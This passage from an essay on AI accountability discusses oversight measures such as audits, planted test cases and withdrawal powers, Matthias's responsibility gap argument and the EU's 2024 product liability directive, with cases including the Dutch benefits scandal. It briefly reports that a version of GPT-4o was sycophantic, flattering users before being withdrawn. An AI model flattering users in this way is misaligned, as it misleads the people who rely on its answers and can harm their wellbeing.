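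The AI Act partly answers this objection. It requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, so an official who isn't allowed to overrule the software isn't a lawful overseer, and appointing one doesn't relieve the provider or the deployer of its own duties. But an official can have formal authority and still know that every override will lead to an argument with her manager. A reviewer with enough time, good information and real freedom to disagree, however, shares the blame if she approves everything unread. To tell these situations apart, an investigator needs to know how many files the reviewer had, what she could see and what happened to colleagues who overrode the system.

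### Oversight without explaining each case

People can also oversee a system as a whole, even when nobody can explain its individual outputs. This kind of oversight relies on outcome statistics, random audits, limits on use and the power to withdraw the system.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome statistics | Uneven error rates between groups, sudden shifts after retraining | Errors in cases nobody checks |
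| Random audits | Missed cases, bad overrides, feedback loops | Rare faults, unless the sample is large |
| Limits on use | Nothing, but they reduce the damage from faults nobody has found | Staff who ignore the limits |
| Power to withdraw | Nothing, but it ends harm somebody has found | Harm nobody measured |

Outcome statistics could have revealed the discrimination that the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment missed. A bank that counts how often the system recommends equally qualified men and women can see a pattern that isn't visible in any single loan decision. The statistics don't explain the pattern, and they arrive late, because an agency that flags cases for investigation learns whether a flag was right only after the investigation.

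They also miss the reviewer's own mistakes. In the earlier example, the agency investigates the 870 people whose flags stand and never learns that it wrongly let 70 others go. If it audited a random 50 of the 130 overridden cases by investigating them anyway, about 27 would turn out to have been flagged correctly. The agency would then know that its reviewer is wrong more often than right when she overrules the model. Auditing a random sample of people the model never flagged would also show how many cases the model misses.

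Audits are much less likely to catch rare faults. If a fault affects one applicant in 1,000, an audit of 300 random files has a 74 per cent chance of including none of the affected people. The agency would need to audit about 3,000 files for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Complaints may well reveal such a fault sooner, if someone collects them and looks for similarities.

An agency can also test its reviewers by slipping files with known answers in among the real ones. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If a reviewer catches 10 of 50 planted errors, the agency knows that she overrides about 20 per cent of wrong flags. By also planting correctly flagged files, it can work out whether her review does more good than harm.

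Limits on how a model is used can protect people even when nobody has found the fault in it. A benefits office could let a model decide whose papers to check first but forbid it to delay anyone's payment. A family wrongly given a high score would then lose some time but still have money for rent. But such limits weaken unless someone checks that staff follow them. The Dutch tax authorities built their risk model to select applications for review, but a fraud team also looked up its scores to add to tips about possible fraud.

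The power to withdraw a system is most useful when someone has decided in advance what should trigger it. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, whereas Rotterdam kept using its model for years after finding bias. The city could have committed in advance to suspending the model if one group's share of wrong flags stayed above a fixed limit for two consecutive months. Officials then couldn't have renegotiated the limit each time the results were bad. Withdrawal also requires a fallback, which may be no better, as Amsterdam found when it tested its own caseworkers.

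These measures do little to help someone dispute a particular decision, so they can't replace the explanations of individual cases that the courts require.

Green proposes moving oversight to an earlier stage. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public could review both before the agency went ahead. Some uses would stay off limits, and the agency would track overrides afterwards and stop using the system if oversight failed. Governments would adopt fewer systems, and more slowly. The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can test reviewers on planted errors before families have to rely on them.

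## Who is responsible when nobody understood the system

Even good tests and careful reviewers will miss some faults, and a system's developers may then say that they could not have known what it would do. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this excuse is sometimes valid for everyone involved, so blaming anyone would be unjust. Other philosophers have disputed nearly every step of his argument. EU law largely avoids the question by making manufacturers pay for some kinds of harm whether or not they deserve blame.

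### Matthias's argument

Matthias writes that the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does when it works as the instruction manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. If someone burns down his house with a candle, it is his own fault, but if the candle explodes, people blame the maker. The operator has control over the machine because she can learn from the manual what to expect.

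Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement:

1. It is just to blame someone for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it.
3. Its manufacturer and operator therefore cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. It is therefore unjust to blame either of them for what it does there.

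One of his examples is an office tower whose elevators learn from the building's traffic. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer replies that the elevators had changed their own settings since it installed them. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that the elevators will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time, but it can't predict what they will do on a given afternoon. Because they learn by trial and error, they are bound to make some mistakes.

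In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual doesn't properly warn of the dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

Some accidents were nobody's fault even before machines could learn. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a vehicle on Mars in a hole while steering it through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. Society shares such losses through taxes and insurance. Matthias worries that learning machines will make these cases much more common, because tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for fixed programs and people won't want to give them up.

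### Control, knowledge and the decision to deploy

Someone can lack control at the moment of an accident and still be responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not steer, but she knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the user of a self-driving car. Both know what kinds of accident are possible, even though they don't know when or where one will happen.

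Ignorance is also a poor excuse for someone who had a duty to find out. This largely applies to the Dutch tax authorities, who wrongly told the regulator that they did not use nationality to select people. It also applies, to some extent, to OpenAI, which released the flattering version of GPT-4o without testing it for sycophancy.

What a developer ought to know changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm that copied itself much faster than he had expected. Such programs were then so new that philosophers could reasonably ask whether he had been negligent, but nobody could use novelty as an excuse today. A company that now gives comments thirty times the value of likes has far less excuse than Facebook had in January 2018, and even then an employee had asked whether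 the new points would favour controversy.

### What the elevator's maker could have known

Most of the systems in the earlier sections do not learn in the way Matthias describes. The Dutch scorecards, Rotterdam's decision trees and GPT-4o changed only when staff retrained them, and somebody could have compared each new version with the old one before using it. Online learning changes a system while it is in use, which leaves no pause for that comparison, but a person still decides whether to switch it on and how far the system may change.

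The manufacturer could have foreseen the executive's long wait from the elevators' objective. Suppose people call an elevator 1,000 times a day and training rewards the shortest average wait.

| What the elevators do | Waiting times | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Serve everyone evenly | 1,000 calls at 40 seconds | 40.0 seconds |
| Neglect one caller | 999 calls at 35 seconds, one at 1,800 | 36.8 seconds |

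The elevators' objective favours leaving one person stranded for half an hour because that saves everyone else five seconds. An engineer could work this out without knowing what the elevators had learned, though she couldn't say who would be stranded or when. She could also prevent it with a hand-written rule that no call may wait longer than five minutes.

Matthias considers statistical predictions but rejects them because, he writes, knowing that 97 per cent of elevators run within 1 per cent of their best performance is no guarantee against errors. But responsibility doesn't require a guarantee. If the manufacturer knows that one call in a million leaves a passenger waiting half an hour, it should expect this to happen about every 100 days in a building with 10,000 calls a day.

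This makes Matthias's footnote about warnings more important than he admits. If the manufacturer warns in the manual that the elevators sometimes strand people, the building's owner installs them knowing this and is responsible by Matthias's own rule about manuals. If the manual has no such warning, the manufacturer is responsible. So somebody is responsible for the missed meeting, as long as the manufacturer knew about the danger or should have known.

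### Whether opacity is a choice

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) rejects the idea that algorithms are beyond understanding. People build them for a purpose, based on choices and assumptions. In his view, existing power structures turn software into black boxes, but people can always understand it at a higher level by looking at its design, its goals and what it does.

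He is right about many of the systems described above. The Dutch tax office withheld a readable list from the people it affected, and Lighthouse Reports explained Rotterdam's scores without having to read the 500 trees. But *Transparency as design publicity* points out that the dispute depends mostly on what "explaining the model" means. Kroll's higher level covers design understanding and output testing, which often gives a case explanation too, but it doesn't give anyone mechanism understanding of a large language model. Anthropic's researchers had full access to Claude's weights and still traced only a small fraction of what it computed.

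But Kroll's higher level is usually enough for questions of blame. To judge whether a company should have released a model, a court mainly needs to know what the company wanted the model to do and what its tests had shown. The company can provide both even if nobody can interpret the weights.

### Blaming the machine, or everyone

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. He argues in part that people can hold an AI system itself to account by sanctioning it and correcting its behaviour, much as they do with one another.

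Correcting a machine is useful, but it doesn't replace holding someone responsible. OpenAI could restore an older GPT-4o, but the model could not compensate anyone its flattery had harmed or justify what it had told them. The handbook chapter adds that punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer from it, and that today's machines can't. Someone also has to care enough about a fault to correct it, so Tigard's proposal still depends on people doing their job.

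Sometimes nobody seems to be to blame because too many people share the fault, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and two researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any one person. The machine did not learn, so learning can't explain the difficulty. Facebook's ranking failures and the Dutch benefits scandal resemble the Therac-25 case more than Matthias's elevators.

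### What is left of the gap

Matthias's side can reasonably reply that knowing something may go wrong is not enough for blame. Everyone who releases a learning system knows that, so developers would be guilty of every accident, however careful they had been. The driver with epilepsy knew about a specific danger and could have taken a taxi. A developer who has tested for every danger known to experts, and warned her customers about the rest, seems to have done nothing wrong. It would be unfair to blame her if her system caused a kind of harm that nobody had thought of.

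*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* bases this reply on Aristotle, who listed not knowing one's instrument among the kinds of ignorance. People who use opaque models are ignorant in this way, and the developers partly are too.

The handbook chapter accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. So Matthias is right that such gaps can occur, but he greatly overestimates how often. Krueger and colleagues came fairly close to such a case when they built a simulated news feed in which a standard training technique unexpectedly made readers' interests drift faster. A company would have had a decent excuse for using this technique on real readers before the researchers published their results, but not for using it today without measuring the drift.

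Amsterdam's officials also have a decent defence, for a different reason. They tested their welfare model for bias and dropped it after the trial. They should answer questions about the trial, but it is hard to see what they deserve blame for. The Dutch tax office has a weaker excuse because it could easily have tested its model and did not.

### Whether a gap would matter

The philosopher Peter Königs asks why a responsibility gap would be a problem. The handbook chapter considers two answers. One is that people need blame to prevent further harm, but a programmer can often repair a biased hiring tool without anyone being punished. The other is that blame shows respect for the victim, but people can show respect in other ways, such as by holding a funeral for a dead soldier.

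Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator will wrong somebody whatever she does, and it might be kinder to let a machine choose. This may be true, but few of the decisions in the earlier sections were tragic in this sense. For example, a developer deciding whether to check a model for bias does not have to choose between two terrible options.

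Simpson and Müller compare AI systems to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They accept such accidents if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible and kept it low both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this gives engineers too much power to decide what counts as safe enough. They note that courts have moved away from relying on doctors' opinions alone in medical negligence cases, partly because those opinions can reflect the profession's interests.

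They also point out that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to prevent harm. A repair helps only if somebody wants to make it, and Facebook's management did not use some of the repairs its staff had tested. A ceremony would not have helped the Dutch parents much, since they needed money and an explanation.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people use "responsibility" for several different things, any of which may be missing. They distinguish four gaps:

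| Gap | Who is missing | Their example | A possible case from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Drift in the simulated news feed |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who can't explain a diagnosis made with software | Dutch case workers who did not know why a family had a high score |
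| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to the public | Contractors who can't or won't explain failures in US welfare software | The tax authorities' wrong answers to the regulator |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their duty to prevent harm, and are able to | A manager who sincerely believes that harm to users is not her concern | Rotterdam's bias test, which nobody ran |

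Machine learning is only part of the reason responsibility is hard to assign. When case workers decided each application themselves, a citizen could at least ask the person who had refused her why. Software, even if it is made entirely of hand-written rules, moves much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, who never meet the citizen and often work for a private company.

Closing one responsibility gap can leave the others open. After the Dutch scandal, the cabinet resigned and the government began paying compensation, but parents still could not learn why the model had selected them. Explanations alone are not enough, since for years nobody at the tax office acted on the readable scorecards. People can also close the culpability gap wrongly, by blaming an overseer who had little control.

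A culpability gap can close even if the system remains opaque. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon that then unlawfully kills civilians. People can reasonably blame the commander for using it, even if nobody can explain why it selected that target.

As a remedy they propose "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can and can't do, knows her duty and can fulfil it. Tracking requires the people and machines together to respond to the reasons that should guide them. Facebook in 2020 arguably met the tracing condition, because Mark Zuckerberg had his staff's diagnosis and the power to change the feed. It failed the tracking condition if harm to users was among the relevant reasons, since he would not accept a fix that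 reduced engagement by much.

The difficulty is deciding which reasons count, and for whom. An advertiser and a worried parent would probably list different ones. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci require designers to identify everyone involved and their reasons, but this doesn't settle whose reasons should take priority.

### Compensation without blame

Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together for most of his paper, and so gives little attention to an option that lawmakers have used for decades. A court can order a manufacturer to compensate the victim of a defective product even if the manufacturer took every possible care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates this kind of liability for software. It covers products released after 8 December 2026, while older products remain under rules from 1985. (The date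 in the original text, which also appears in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, was 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.)

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. The European Union adds in the recitals, which explain the articles, that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. This is almost the reverse of Matthias's conclusion, because a manufacturer can't use the machine's unpredictability as an excuse. Nor can a manufacturer escape liability for an otherwise defective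 product by putting a warning in the manual.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. They can't use this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, and they generally have control for as long as they can send updates.

If continuous learning substantially changes a product, the directive treats it as newly released. This restarts the period for claims, which usually ends ten years after release. If a company sells a robot in 2027 and learning substantially changes it in 2033, an injured person may be able to claim until 2043. However, where safety law doesn't define a substantial change, a change that the manufacturer foresaw in its first risk assessment generally won't count as substantial.

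One defence closely matches what is left of Matthias's gap. A manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was in its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company's own ignorance is no defence. The model's opacity should not be enough either, because a test can reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody can explain. EU countries may keep existing laws that rule out this defence, and may add new ones for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

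### A claim over a galloping robot

Matthias also imagined a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then injures a child. Suppose a company sells such a robot in 2027, and two years later it runs into a girl and breaks her wrist. Her family pays €2,000 for her treatment, €300 for her broken tablet and €1,500 for the damaged robot. The family can claim €2,300, because the directive doesn't cover damage to the defective product itself. National law determines whether the girl also gets money for her pain.

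The family must normally prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. They can't read the robot's neural network, but they have videos of it walking slowly when it was new and galloping shortly before the accident. If the court finds their claim plausible, it can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results and saved versions of the software. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present the evidence in a form the family can understand. If the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

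The company might instead comply by handing over millions of weights. If the defect is still excessively difficult to prove, the family only has to show that it is likely, and they don't have to explain how the network works. Suppose their expert runs the latest saved version past a child-sized dummy 100 times and it hits the dummy 12 times, while the version originally sold never hits it. A court would probably accept this as enough. Because a broken wrist is a typical result of being run down by a robot, the court would also presume that the defect caused the injury, unless the company shows, for instance, that the girl had fallen before the robot reached her.

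The company could argue that the galloping began after the sale, but this fails because the company can still update the software. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the danger, but that would be hard to win because the expert found it with a dummy and Matthias described it in print in 2004.

If another firm supplied the defective walking software, the family can demand the full amount from either company and let the two divide the bill. This solves the many hands problem for the family, who don't have to work out who did what.

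The girl's family gets its money, but the court never has to decide whether anyone at the company behaved badly. If the company pays 50 such claims a year, they cost it €115,000, and it may prefer that to spending €500,000 on a safer robot unless a regulator or bad publicity forces it to act. The liability rules would then leave the active responsibility gap open.

### What the directive leaves out

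The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that people don't use only for work, and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim for these. The European Union states that financial loss without such damage, privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The executive in Matthias's elevator example would therefore get no compensation for his missed meeting.

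Most of the people in the earlier sections would do no better, even if the systems that harmed them had come out after the starting date:

| Person | Main harm | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch parent selected partly for her nationality | Discrimination and a late payment | No |
| Austrian customer refused a phone contract | No contract, for reasons she could not learn | No |
| Facebook user with an angrier feed | Worse political debate | No |
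| Chatbot user whom flattery has made ill | Medically recognised psychological harm | Possibly, if a defect caused it |

The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers and importers, and sometimes to sellers and online marketplaces. A bank that only uses someone else's biased scoring software is not liable under it. A city that builds its own welfare model may count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes organisations that develop products for their own use, and the recitals treat products made for publicly funded services as commercial. But this would rarely help a welfare recipient, since the directive does not cover discrimination or lost benefits. It also exempts free and open-source software developed outside any business.

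People can still sue under other laws, such as data protection law or national rules on fault. In a fault-based claim, victims have to show that somebody did something wrong, so they again face the problem of getting evidence out of an opaque system.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. According to draft text in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims for damage caused by AI systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

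If a biased model refuses a woman a loan, she therefore still depends largely on her own country's rules of evidence. She can demand an explanation under the rulings on credit scoring and use it in court, but it might not include the company's test results. The proposed directive would not have helped against a careful developer, because it still required fault. A duty to disclose evidence helps most in cases like the Dutch one, where the fault was easy to see once someone outside the tax office had read the scorecards.
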